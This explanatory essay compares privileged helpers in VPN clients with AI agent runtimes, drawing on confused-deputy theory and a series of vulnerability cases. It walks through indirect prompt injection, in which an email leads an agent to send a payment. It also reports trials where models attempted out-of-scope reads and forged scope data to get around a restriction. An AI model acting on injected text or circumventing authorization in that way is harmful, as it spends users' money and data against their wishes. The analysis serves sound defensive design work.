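# Privileged helper daemons and tool-using AI agents: what VPN client privilege-escalation cases suggest

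## How VPN clients and AI agents split work between a front end and a privileged part

A virtual private network (VPN) client sends a computer's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, usually one owned by the user's employer or a company that sells privacy services. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it do things such as read mail, edit files, run programs and make payments. Both divide their work in a similar way between a less-trusted front end, which turns what the user wants into requests, and a privileged part, which has the authority to carry them out. The front end is the window with the "connect" button in a VPN client and the model in an agent.

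VPN clients have a long record of security failures at the boundary between the front end and the privileged part. Researchers have repeatedly shown that an ordinary program could take control of a whole machine by getting a VPN client's privileged part to act for it. AI agents are newer, and their developers are still deciding how much authority to give them and where to check how they use it.

### Why a VPN client needs system rights

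Connecting to a VPN changes how the whole computer reaches the network. The client creates a virtual network interface, which the operating system treats as another network card. It edits the routing table, the list that determines which interface each packet leaves by, so that traffic goes through the virtual interface into the encrypted tunnel. It usually also changes the DNS settings, which specify the servers that turn website names into numerical addresses. Otherwise, the local network could still see which sites the user looked up. Many clients add a "kill switch" that blocks traffic when the tunnel drops.

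These settings affect every program and account on the machine. Someone who controls the default route or the DNS servers can send everyone's traffic through a computer they choose, so operating systems reserve such changes for administrators. On Windows, according to Microsoft, the function that adds a route returns an access-denied error unless the caller belongs to the Administrators group. Linux divides the powers of root, its administrator account, into smaller permissions called capabilities. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, a single capability covers routing tables, interface configuration and the firewall, so a process that needs only to add a route can also rewrite the firewall.

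The easy solution is to run the entire client as an administrator. OpenVPN, the open-source program inside many commercial clients, worked this way on Windows through its 2.3 releases. But this gives full rights to a large amount of code. A VPN interface draws maps, downloads server lists and reads files that the user can edit, and any faulty code in it then runs with full control of the machine. OpenVPN's notes on its Windows service describe how users could attach a script to a connection, and when the main program ran as administrator, so did the script. The Eclectic Light Company's *XPC*, an explainer from a website about Macs, states that apps must never run as root and that code needing root belongs in a separate process built for the purpose.

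A VPN client could ask for an administrator's password whenever it needs to change something. The Dutch security firm Securify, in its series *Researching VPN applications*, calls this highly inconvenient for users, though it also leaves an attacker less to exploit. Most developers who reject this option have the client ask for the password once, at installation or first use, and install a background service that keeps the rights from then on. Such a service, called a privileged helper, runs with administrator, root or SYSTEM rights (SYSTEM is the Windows account with the widest powers) and carries out requests for a front end. This removes the repeated password prompts, but it also means that a person no longer approves each change.

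Securify examined ten clients with this design, including NordVPN, ExpressVPN, Mullvad, ProtonVPN and Surfshark. The firm picked them because they had such a service, so the list doesn't show what share of all VPN clients use one, but it does show that the design is common among well-known products. The design is still in use, as Firezone's 2026 security advisory *Windows GUI Client pipes accept local processes* describes an interface without elevated rights and a tunnel service that runs as Local System (the SYSTEM account).

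### From the click to the changed route

OpenVPN explains its current Windows design with an example user, joe, who has no administrator rights. The interface runs under joe's account. When joe connects, the interface requests a new OpenVPN process with certain options from the privileged helper. The helper starts the process, also under joe's account, and keeps a private channel open to it. The process can negotiate the encrypted connection with the remote server using joe's rights. For steps that need more rights, such as setting an address, adding a route or changing DNS, it sends a request to the helper over the channel. The helper makes the change, and cleans up if the process crashes.

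Other clients gave the helper more to do. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, described how the NordVPN and ProtonVPN clients for Windows worked in 2018. When the user clicked "connect", the interface sent a whole OpenVPN configuration file to the service, which then ran OpenVPN with that file and with administrator rights. The user sees the same button and result in both designs, but in joe's case the code that talks to the remote server has only joe's rights. In the design Talos examined, that code had administrator rights, and a file from the unprivileged interface controlled what it did.

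Interface and helper are separate processes, so they need a local channel between them, and each operating system has its own customary one:

- On macOS it is often XPC, Apple's system for passing structured messages between a program and a service.
- On Windows it is usually a named pipe, which Borot (2026), in *Hooking Windows Named Pipes*, describes as a communication channel that normally runs in both directions.
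- On Linux it is typically a UNIX domain socket, which programs use much like a network connection that never leaves the machine.

Lewczak (2025), in *Inter-process Communication Vulnerability*, notes that these channels all exist to let a component with few privileges invoke functions in one with more. The developer wants the VPN interface to be able to do this, but the channel is dangerous if another program on the computer can also reach it.

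### Local privilege escalation

In a local privilege escalation, a program already running on a machine with ordinary rights gains administrator or system rights. OpenVPN's developers saw this risk while they were still designing their helper. A planning page last changed in 2012 records a warning from James Yonan, the project's founder, that if any program could use the helper's channel, malware otherwise limited to the user's own account could change the default route. He argued that the project would then have introduced a privilege escalation flaw by its own design. The flaws that Talos reported in 2018 went further, letting a standard Windows user run arbitrary code as an administrator.

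Privilege escalation matters even though the attacker must already be running code on the machine, because the ordinary account is supposed to limit what that code can do. A malicious program that arrives in an email attachment and runs as joe can read joe's documents, but it normally can't read other people's files, switch off the security software or install a driver. With system rights it can do all of that. On a company laptop, the attacker may also be the employee, who is deliberately not an administrator. OpenVPN's planning page lists stopping users from altering the VPN client's behaviour as a goal for such machines.

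On a home computer with a single user, the gain is smaller because most of what is worth stealing (photographs, mail, a logged-in bank session) is already in that user's account, where many AI agents also operate.

### One task given to an agent

A language model on its own only produces output. To let it act, a developer supplies tools, named functions such as "search the inbox" or "issue a refund", each with a description and a list of the values it accepts. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of these functions with given values. The agent runtime is the ordinary software around the model that receives tool calls and executes them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes this division plainly: "The model never runs anything on its own."

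OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same procedure. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, and the application runs the corresponding code with the values in the call and sends back the output. The model then replies with an answer or further calls, and the loop continues for as long as the task requires. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code and returns the result to the model on its own servers instead of the developer's computers.

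*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The runtime passes the request to the model, which returns a call to the mail-reading tool. The runtime executes the call with the user's mail credentials and adds the messages to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. But anyone can send an email, and one of these messages contains a sentence requesting a payment. The model treats the sentence as part of its task. It hands the payment to a second agent that handles finance, without telling it that the user had allowed only reading. A payment tool receives a valid credential and sends the money.

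The payment service at the end of this chain does check who is calling, and the check succeeds because the credential is genuine. Nothing in the call shows that a stranger's email prompted it. *Authorization Architectures* treats this as an example of the confused deputy, an old name for a program that has authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it.

How much authority a runtime holds depends on the product. In a customer-service agent, it may be access to a single database and a refund function. Agents that people install on their own computers tend to have far more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied the source code of OpenClaw, one such agent, which has access to the command line, files, the browser, messaging apps and stored passwords. It runs with all the privileges of the user who launches it. Between the user's goal and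 the agent's action, separate components assemble the prompt, interpret the model's output, dispatch tool calls and check permissions. A fault in any of them can undo what the others do correctly. For instance, a model's refusal of a dangerous request has no effect if the component that reads the model's output discards it. These are ordinary software faults, and Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone.

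The operating system runs joe's VPN interface and the helper as separate processes with different rights. In a local agent such as OpenClaw, every component runs with the same rights, so no internal barrier contains a fault in one of them. The runtime has more privilege than the model, which can't do anything by itself, and more than the stranger who wrote the email, but no more than the user. An outside attacker who succeeds against the runtime gains the user's authority, whereas an attacker who succeeds against a VPN helper already has access to the user's account and gains control of the machine.

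### Indirect prompt injection

The email in the invoice example is an indirect prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page, email or tool result that a model follows as if it were an instruction. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction into the normal interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits early work by Greshake and colleagues in 2023 with demonstrating indirect injection across applications built on language models. Its own definition emphasizes that the text influences what the agent does even though the text's source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent.

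*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces this weakness to applications placing the developer's instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context, without a reliable way to preserve the boundary between them. A conventional program can store an email as data without executing any of it, but a model reads the email and the user's request in the same way, so it may act on a sentence in the email that looks like a request.

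The attacker therefore needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only a place to put content that the agent will later read, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out. A program attacking a VPN helper must already be running on the victim's computer, whereas knowing the email address may be enough to attack an agent that reads mail.

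### Two principles from 1975

The standard vocabulary for judging such designs comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight principles for protection mechanisms. Two of them apply directly to a front end with a privileged part.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with only the rights the job requires. It limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to inspect when a privilege may have been misused. Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from it that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They also distinguish authenticating,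 which means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorising, which means granting access.

Splitting a VPN client in two applies the principle of least privilege, because the interface loses rights that it never needed. But the split makes complete mediation harder. When the helper adds a route, the operating system checks the helper's account, which has full rights, and allows the change. It no longer checks the program that made the original request, so the helper has to do that itself, in code that the VPN company wrote. An agent runtime has to do the same kind of checking when it uses the user's credentials to act on a model's output. The mail or payment service can check the credential, but only the agent's own software is in a position to check whether the user wanted that particular email or payment.

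VPN developers have had years to learn how to write such checks, often after a researcher showed that an earlier attempt had failed. The similarity between the two designs suggests that agent developers could reuse what they learned, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives several reasons for doubt: a model's decisions depend on the wording of its prompt and vary by chance; authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services; and the hostile request arrives as content inside a document or message instead of as an explicit call to the program. A VPN helper can be built to refuse requests from every program except its own interface. It is less clear what the equivalent protection would be for an agent, whose requests come from its own model even when a stranger's email has shaped them.

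## What a confused deputy is, and which part of an agent is one

How much agent developers can learn from VPN clients depends partly on which part of an agent corresponds to the VPN helper. Security researchers give two different answers, both drawing on a case that the software architect Norm Hardy described in the 1980s.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Tymshare's programmers had modified it to collect statistics on which language features customers used and write them to a file named STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they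 gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

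Every permission check worked as designed. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The operating system checked the permission of the program opening the file. That program was the compiler, so the rules didn't require the system to check whether the customer could write to BILL.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing outside the customer's directory wouldn't work, since customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from writing to SYSX wouldn't work either, because that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and because somebody with rights in SYSX might properly want output there. A ban on BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend it whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct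 until Tymshare granted the licence, and noticing the change would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

His explanation is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence. It should have used the customer's authority to write debugging output and the licence to write statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which applied to a given write. Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let a program select one of its two authorities. A request to open BILL then correctly failed when the customer's authority was selected. The fix didn't generalise, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities and the system also had to protect things other than files.

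### Capabilities, and where they stop helping

Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it to write statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to pass.

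Linux uses the word "capabilities" in a different sense, for the privileges a VPN client needs in order to change routes. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the POSIX mechanism of that name has a fixed list of broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the system. It can't express a right to one particular file. Agent developers use the word in a third sense in "capability gating", which means deciding in advance which tools an agent can call.

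Miller and colleagues trace Hardy's problem to two properties of the system. The compiler's authority was ambient, meaning that it applied to whatever the compiler tried to open, without the compiler having to select it. The file's name was also passed separately from the right to write to it, so a file chosen by one party could be written to with another party's permission. Removing ambient authority helps because a program can then keep a separate permission for each purpose, but a program that tries every permission it holds until one works can still make the same mistake. Combining the file's name with the right to use it prevents an attacker from naming a file that they have no right to use.

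But in some attacks, the attacker never names anything. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk distinguish explicit designation, where the attacker supplies the reference to the target, from implicit designation, where the deputy already holds that reference for a legitimate reason and the attacker influences what the deputy writes there. In their simplest example of implicit designation, a privileged program copies the contents of a place that anyone can write to into a place that only the program can write to, and withholding capabilities from the attacker does not prevent the attack.

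Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent all confused-deputy attacks only under strong restrictions. In effect, privileged code must never hold a reference to anything an attacker wants to alter but can't alter directly, which they concede would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They propose instead to track provenance, with a system that labels every value by the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write low-labeled values to protected places. An agent that reads email and then updates a calendar or a customer database is close to their copying example, so the limits of capabilities matter more for agents than Hardy's story alone would suggest.

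### A definition, and three faults that look similar

Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from multiple sources, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. The word "inappropriately" leaves a lot open. More specific conditions appear in CWE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws. According to the entry, a program that forwards requests is vulnerable when:

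- it has different access from the component that sends it the request;
- the attacker can't make the request to the target directly; and
- the attacker can create a request that the program isn't meant to forward on the sender's behalf.

Rajani and colleagues give what they believe is the first formal test for whether a program is free of confused-deputy attacks. A program passes if, for everything the attacker wants to alter, either nothing the attacker does changes its final value or the attacker could have written that value without the program's help. A compiler that bills customers more for longer programs would fail this test, because customers influence a billing file that they can't write to, even though the compiler's owner wants that to happen. The revised definition therefore exempts code that the programmer has explicitly marked as acting on someone else's behalf.

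A confused deputy can be defined as a program that uses its own authority to produce an effect chosen by someone who lacks that authority, when whoever granted the authority didn't intend to let that person choose the effect.

The confused deputy problem is different from a missing login check. Adding a password fixes a database that accepts connections from anyone, but it wouldn't have helped in Hardy's case, because the customer was genuine. AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud services, describes a modern version. A contractor, Example Corp, has permission to work in many customers' accounts. One customer asks it to work on "my account" but identifies somebody else's, and Example Corp uses the access that the other customer gave it. This can happen even if Example Corp knows exactly which customer is asking. The documentation's fix is a unique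 identifier for each customer, which Example Corp assigns and includes in its requests. Each customer's account then rejects requests with the wrong identifier. A VPN helper that accepts requests from every program on the machine has both problems, because it doesn't check who is calling and it uses its system rights on any caller's behalf.

In code injection, the attacker's data runs as a command. The standard example is SQL injection, where a database executes part of the text someone types into a web form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that parameterised queries prevent this because the database can then never interpret the input as an instruction. At Tymshare, BILL was only ever a file name, so a perfect separation of data from commands would have changed nothing. The distinction isn't completely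 firm. According to CWE, SQL injection could also be called a confused deputy, since the vulnerable program already had the authority that the attacker exploited, and Rajani and colleagues say that their copying example could model SQL injection. The difference matters mainly because the two faults need different repairs.

Excess privilege was only part of Hardy's problem. The compiler needed to write to one file, STAT, but could write to an entire directory. Hardy warns readers who look for another solution that STAT needs protection as well. If Tymshare had limited the licence to STAT, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. A program can also have far too much privilege without being a confused deputy. For example, a clock program that runs as administrator but takes no input from anyone can't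 be steered by an outsider.

### Two uses of the term for AI agents

Researchers who write about agents disagree on how much the term covers. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve it for an agent that uses its own rights on behalf of a user who lacks them. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access or influence b. The members of these pairs can be users, tools, files, databases or the agent itself. S_auth is the set of users and system processes that are currently logged in. A confused-deputy attack occurs when the agent's action reaches a target and all three of these hold:

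user ∈ S_auth, (user, target) ∉ R, (agent, target) ∈ R

The user has logged in properly but isn't allowed to reach the target, while the agent is allowed to. In their example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an assistant to show everyone's salaries. The assistant has access because it does administrative work, and it answers the question.

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection separately, as a case where an agent follows an instruction from a source outside S_auth and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. The second condition is there because people often want an agent to follow outside text. For example, an agent asked to follow a recipe on a website should use the oven temperature it specifies, even though the website is an unauthenticated source. A summarising agent that obeys a customer's email telling it to send away the whole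 customer list meets both conditions.

They also separate both of these from capability misuse, in which the agent does something it has permission to do but that doesn't serve the task. For example, an agent asked for recipe ideas might look through the user's medical records. No outsider is involved, and the agent doesn't exceed its user's rights.

By these definitions, the email that triggered a payment in the invoice example is a case of prompt injection but not of a confused deputy, because the user was entitled to make payments from the account. Many other writers would call it both. *Silent Egress* (2026) applies the term "confused deputy" to an agent that leaks data after reading a web page, reasoning that a less-privileged source has manipulated the agent into misusing its network access. It adds that the uncertainty here is about what the user intended, rather than about which party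 the deputy is serving, as in traditional cases. David C also prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, but with a deputy that is "inherently confusable".

The two uses differ in whose rights they compare with the agent's. The formula fits the invoice case if we replace the user with the stranger who wrote the email and drop the login condition: (stranger, account) ∉ R and (agent, account) ∈ R. The broader use fits the history of the term better. CWE's entry covers any "request, message, or directive" from an upstream component, and Hardy's explanation depends on authority from two sources, not on whether the customer had logged in.

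The narrower use is easier to test for, because most systems already record who has logged in and what each person may access. Testing for prompt injection requires knowing which of the agent's inputs caused an action, where that input came from and whether the action served the task. Siu and colleagues use the term "oracles" for ideal functions that would determine these three things, which real systems can only approximate. They describe identifying the input that caused an action as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

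They classify the salary case, a little awkwardly, as a failure of source authorisation, the requirement that instructions come from authenticated sources. But the employee is authenticated, so the case passes that part of their formal security condition. It fails the part that requires the permission graph to allow information to flow from each source to each destination, because no permitted link runs from the employee to the personnel database. Checking where the instruction came from therefore won't reveal the narrow kind of confused deputy, which depends on what the user may reach.

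A remedy for the narrow kind can also fail to prevent the broad kind. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the rights that everyone in the task's delegation chain holds. This would stop the salary request, because the employee's rights don't include the personnel database. It wouldn't necessarily stop the invoice payment, because the user and the agent can both make payments and the email's author isn't part of the chain. The limit would exclude the payment only if the chain also recorded that the user had granted only reading rights for this task, and the first agent in the example failed to pass on that restriction.

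The VPN flaws that Cisco Talos reported in 2018 fit the narrow definition well, because a logged-in user who couldn't run code as an administrator supplied the configuration file to a service that could. In the invoice case, the instruction comes from a stranger who has never logged in, and the user is the victim.

### The runtime as deputy, or the model

The broader use doesn't specify which part of the agent is the deputy. In a simpler version of the invoice example, a single agent both reads the email and sends the payment, and the email names an unfamiliar account.

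One view is that the runtime is the deputy and the model is its front end. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, puts the runtime and its tools inside the trust boundary and leaves the model outside, as an untrusted parser and planner that may read an attacker's text. The attacker controls content but can't change any code. A tool call is then a request from a component with no authority of its own. The runtime becomes a confused deputy if it checks only that the named tool exists and that the values have the right format, because a stranger's account number has the same format as a supplier's. Mellafe Zuvic found that none of the three agent toolkits he audited checks the actual values by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes the same criticism of agent frameworks generally, arguing that they rely on the model to control access to authority even though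 it is the least trustworthy component.

The alternative is to treat the model as the deputy and the outside text as the requester. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) call a deputy stochastic when it meets three conditions. First, it has authority over more resources than the current request needs and selects which to use. Second, its selection process isn't guaranteed to be correct, so the same input can lead to different choices. Third, it receives instructions and data through a single channel, so anyone who can put text where it reads can compete with its legitimate user for control of it.

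Because of the single channel, they doubt that the classical remedies will work. Passing the deputy a capability, or programming it to check whose authority it is using, works only if the deputy can reliably tell an instruction from data, and they argue that a language model can't. Testing isn't enough either, because a run of successful trials puts a limit on how often the model fails but doesn't show that it never will. They conclude that a system's security shouldn't depend on the model behaving correctly, and that designers should put the authority out of the model's reach.

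Baig and colleagues' own case is a service that stores data for many hotels. Its tools took a hotel identifier as an input, and the service checked that the user was entitled to see that hotel. If a manager is responsible for several hotels, text in a supplier's document can lead the agent to request the wrong one, and the check will pass. Baig and colleagues removed the identifier from the tools and had the service derive the permitted hotels from a signed credential instead. They tested the change in 373 trials with eight model configurations. With the identifier in place, models given a plausible pretext attempted a read outside the task's scope in 26 of 41 trials, and the service allowed all 26. Without it, no tool call could express such a read. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the model got around the restriction by forging the scope information, which it could write to, so the credential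 has to be somewhere the model can't alter. The formal guarantee only confines the agent to data that its user may see, and a hijacked agent could still read any of that data.

It may seem odd to call the model a deputy when it has no password or key and never runs anything itself. What it has is the ability to make the runtime act. The stranger doesn't have that ability, and in the payment example this is enough for both descriptions to be true of the same event:

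| Link in the chain | What the requester lacks | What the deputy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email to model | The ability to call the payment tool | A tool call naming the stranger's account |
| Model to runtime | The payment credential | The credential, and with it the money |

Longer chains have more links of this kind. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a compromised agent with few privileges that sends a forged message to an agent with more. If the second agent accepts the message without verifying its authority, it becomes a deputy for the first.

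A designer who treats the runtime as the deputy would have it check the payment itself. The runtime compares the account and the amount with rules that the model can't change, such as a list of approved payees. The check doesn't depend on why the model made the request, and Mellafe Zuvic notes that it would treat a model with a hidden backdoor in the same way as one that had read a malicious email. The check doesn't stop bad requests that fall within the rules. The stranger can't add a payee, but might still get the agent to pay an approved supplier for work that nobody did. This is implicit designation, which Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities can't stop.

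*DelegateGuard* (2026) identifies a related limit. It puts a monitor between the model and every operation that moves data, so the model proposes operations and the runtime decides whether to allow them. The paper proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. It concludes that designers must combine capabilities with content monitoring and rules about which information may be released.

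If the model is the deputy, the designer should limit the tool calls it can make while it reads a stranger's text. When the agent processes mail, it might have no payment tool, or one that pays only an invoice the user has already selected, with no account number for the model to fill in. This blocks the stranger's request before it reaches the runtime, even if a list of approved payees would have allowed it. It also makes the agent less useful, because some users want it to pay bills as they arrive by email.

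The lessons from VPN helpers apply most directly to the runtime. The helper and the runtime are both ordinary programs that hold authority, and a developer can add a check to either and expect it to return the same result every time. The model has no close counterpart in a VPN client, whose interface turns a click on "connect" into the same request regardless of what is in the user's email.

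## Checking who sent the request

The simplest protection for a VPN helper is to accept requests only from the VPN client's own interface. This requires caller authentication, which means establishing which program or person sent a request. The operating system can help because it carries the messages and can identify the process at each end. According to *IPVanish VPN macOS Privilege Escalation*, a report by the security firm SecureLayer7, macOS gives the helper a token that identifies the connecting process, and the helper can use it to check the process's code signature. A code signature is cryptographic data that shows who published a program and whether the file has changed since it was signed. The helper can therefore refuse requests from any program that the VPN company didn't sign.

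Several VPN helpers have shipped without this check. At least one had it and still gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

### Helpers that accepted any program

SecureLayer7's March 2026 report describes a flaw in the macOS client of IPVanish, a commercial VPN service. The client's root helper did not check the account or the signature of the program connecting to it. It also started whatever program the request named, so any software already running on the Mac could use it to run code as root. No password prompt appeared, because the user had already approved the helper at installation. TechRadar's *Security researchers found 'critical' flaw in IPVanish Mac VPN app* gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8, presumably on the industry's standard CVSS scale of 0 to 10.

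In a 5 March statement summarised by CyberInsider, IPVanish said that an attacker would first need malware on the device or physical access to it, and that the user would need to have switched from the default protocol, WireGuard, to OpenVPN. SecureLayer7 lists local access to a Mac with the app installed as the only requirement. IPVanish's first condition applies to every local privilege escalation.

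The fix, version 4.10.3, came out on 6 March, which according to CyberInsider was three days after the report. SecureLayer7 had named caller authentication as the most urgent repair. IPVanish instead described a change that stops the helper from taking data from places ordinary users can write to. This makes it harder for an attacker to supply their own file, but it doesn't check who is calling the helper.

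Researchers had told IPVanish about the same problem eight years earlier. *CVE-2018-10192*, an entry dated 17 April 2018 in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers version 3.0.11 of the Mac client. The helper, which had the same name as in 2026, accepted messages from any installed application and ran the program that the message specified. VerSprite, the firm that found the flaw, contacted IPVanish through its support page and then through Facebook. According to VerSprite's advisory, *IPVanish for MacOS*, the company replied that its developers were reviewing the matter. Neither document mentions a fix. IPVanish may have left the flaw in place for eight years, or removed it and brought it back in a later version.

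Researchers found much the same error in two other Mac clients that spring. NVD's *CVE-2018-7716* (2018), published on 5 March, reports that the helper in PrivateVPN 2.0.31 accepted connections from any installed application. The caller could choose the VPN configuration, which could load extra code as root. An entry published eleven days later reports that the helper in VPN Unlimited 4.2.0 let any application run system commands as root. OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-8739* (2018) gives that flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists no vendor fix or workaround.

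In September 2018, Cisco Talos told the makers of Shimo, a Mac program for managing several VPN accounts, that its helper would run text it received as a script, as root. Talos followed up repeatedly, then published the flaw, still unfixed, on 15 April 2019 with a severity score of 9.3. Talos' *Shimo VPN helper tool configureRoutingWithCommand privilege escalation vulnerability* (2019) classes the error as improper input validation and doesn't discuss whether the helper should have checked its callers. Such a check would have made the flaw harder to exploit, but a helper that runs arbitrary scripts as root is dangerous whoever calls it.

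Like IPVanish, AirVPN's Eddie client for Mac had a helper flaw in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14979* (2026), which Spain's national cybersecurity institute published on 6 January, describes an insecure helper service that gave ordinary users root, and scores the flaw 8.5. In May, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9560* (2026) gave a score of 9.4 to a flaw in OpenVPN Connect's background service, which attackers could reach through a local channel. That entry classes the flaw as command injection and doesn't specify whether the service checked its callers, so it is weaker evidence of the same mistake. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24068* describes a clearer match outside VPNs. The macOS helper for VSL's music software contained the function that Apple's framework uses to approve or reject a connection, but the function approved every connection.

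James Yonan's warning about open helper channels was on OpenVPN's planning page by 2012, well before any of these reports. A missing caller check is easy to overlook because the client works normally until some other program sends a request. The cases can't show how many VPN clients have the flaw, since researchers seldom list the products that passed. But the error persisted despite years of public advisories, even in a product that one of them named.

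### Two Cato clients that did check

Cato Networks makes a VPN client that employees use to reach their company's network. Its macOS helper checked its callers incorrectly. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-12374*, versions before 5.13.1 could accept a caller with a self-signed certificate. A certificate links a signing key to a named owner, and an outside authority normally vouches for that link. The owner of a self-signed certificate vouches for it themselves, so anyone can make one. The helper also left a gap during package installation between checking a file and using it, in which an attacker could substitute another file. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of remembered checks applies here, because the file could have changed after the helper checked it.

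OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12374* (2026) dates the flaw to 1 July 2026 and gives it a medium severity score of 6.4. Cato Networks' security notice describes the patch in 5.13.1 as a complete fix. The certificate part of the flaw was an ordinary programming error, since a correct check would have rejected the caller.

Cato's Windows client is the harder case. In *Cato VPN Client*, Laise (2026) disclosed a flaw on 1 October that affects all versions before 6.12.6. The client's service ran as SYSTEM. For each connection, it identified the calling process through Windows, found that process's program file, and compared the file's certificate with the one it expected from Cato. Laise first tried to send commands from an unrelated program, and the service rejected them.

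Cato's interface runs under the ordinary user's account, and Windows gives users considerable control over their own programs, even while they are running. Laise used that control to make a genuine Cato process send requests that Cato's developers hadn't written. The service correctly identified the program from its certificate and accepted the requests. Laise then gained SYSTEM rights through a separate flaw in how the service handled a file that specifies which traffic should go through the tunnel.

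Quarkslab, the security firm that published Laise's work, had seen this before in K7, an antivirus product. K7's developers had patched a flaw in their privileged service by trying to exclude unknown callers, but a researcher got past the patch in a similar way.

The weakness arises because a code signature shows that a file is the one the company published, but not who is directing the program once it is running. The difficulty of an attack depends on how well the operating system protects a user's programs from each other, and developers can make it harder. They can't remove the user's influence altogether, though, because the interface exists to pass on what the user wants. For example, Cato administrators can let users upload the routing file themselves, and even an interface that nobody has tampered with will then pass the SYSTEM service a file that an ordinary user wrote.

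### A genuine sender and a legitimate request

Caller authentication can establish that a request came from a particular program, but not that the request is legitimate. Legitimacy depends on whether someone entitled to choose the request's effect wanted it. In the Cato case, as with Hardy's customer at Tymshare, the sender was genuine but the request wasn't legitimate.

Suppose joe now has a company laptop on which he isn't an administrator. He is allowed to connect to the company network but not to replace system files. The VPN helper can verify that a request comes from joe's copy of the client. If the helper does both tasks for the client, this check protects the machine from other programs but not from joe, or from malware that has taken over his account. Anyone who can control the interface can effectively do anything the helper will do for it.

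In a safer design, the helper treats each request from the interface as though the user, joe, had written it himself, and checks whether joe is allowed to have what was requested. The NordVPN and ProtonVPN services that Talos examined in 2018 needed such a rule for the configuration files they received. With this rule, an attacker who takes over the interface gains much less, because the helper grants only what the user could properly request.

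The caller check is still useful. It keeps out any program that can reach the channel but can't control the interface, and Laise had to do extra work to get past it before finding out whether the service had a flaw worth exploiting. An attacker targeting IPVanish's helper could skip that work. The check is weakest against the interface's own user and much stronger against someone with no foothold on the computer.

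### Agent tools without a caller check

Developers of AI agents have already repeated IPVanish's mistake. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic pioneered, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers test these connections with Anthropic's MCP Inspector, which has a web interface and a proxy, a small server on the developer's computer that starts other programs when the interface requests it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-49596*, published on 13 June 2025, Inspector versions below 0.14.1 had no authentication between the interface and the proxy, so the proxy would launch commands for anyone who could reach it. The entry includes a severity score of 9.4.

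The proxy normally had only the developer's own rights, whereas the IPVanish helper had root, but the proxy was easier to reach. Browsers can send some kinds of request to servers on the user's own computer. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, found that a malicious website could use this to run code on the machine of a developer who visited it, even if the machine had no malware on it beforehand. A local server can therefore receive requests written by strangers, though its developers may have assumed that only local programs would contact it.

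One researcher reported the problem to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, and Lumelsky's firm, Oligo Security, reported it again on 18 April. Version 0.14.1 added a session token, a secret value that the genuine interface must include with its requests. It also made the proxy check each request's origin, the website the browser was displaying when it sent the request. Lumelsky says the origin check completely closed the route from public websites.

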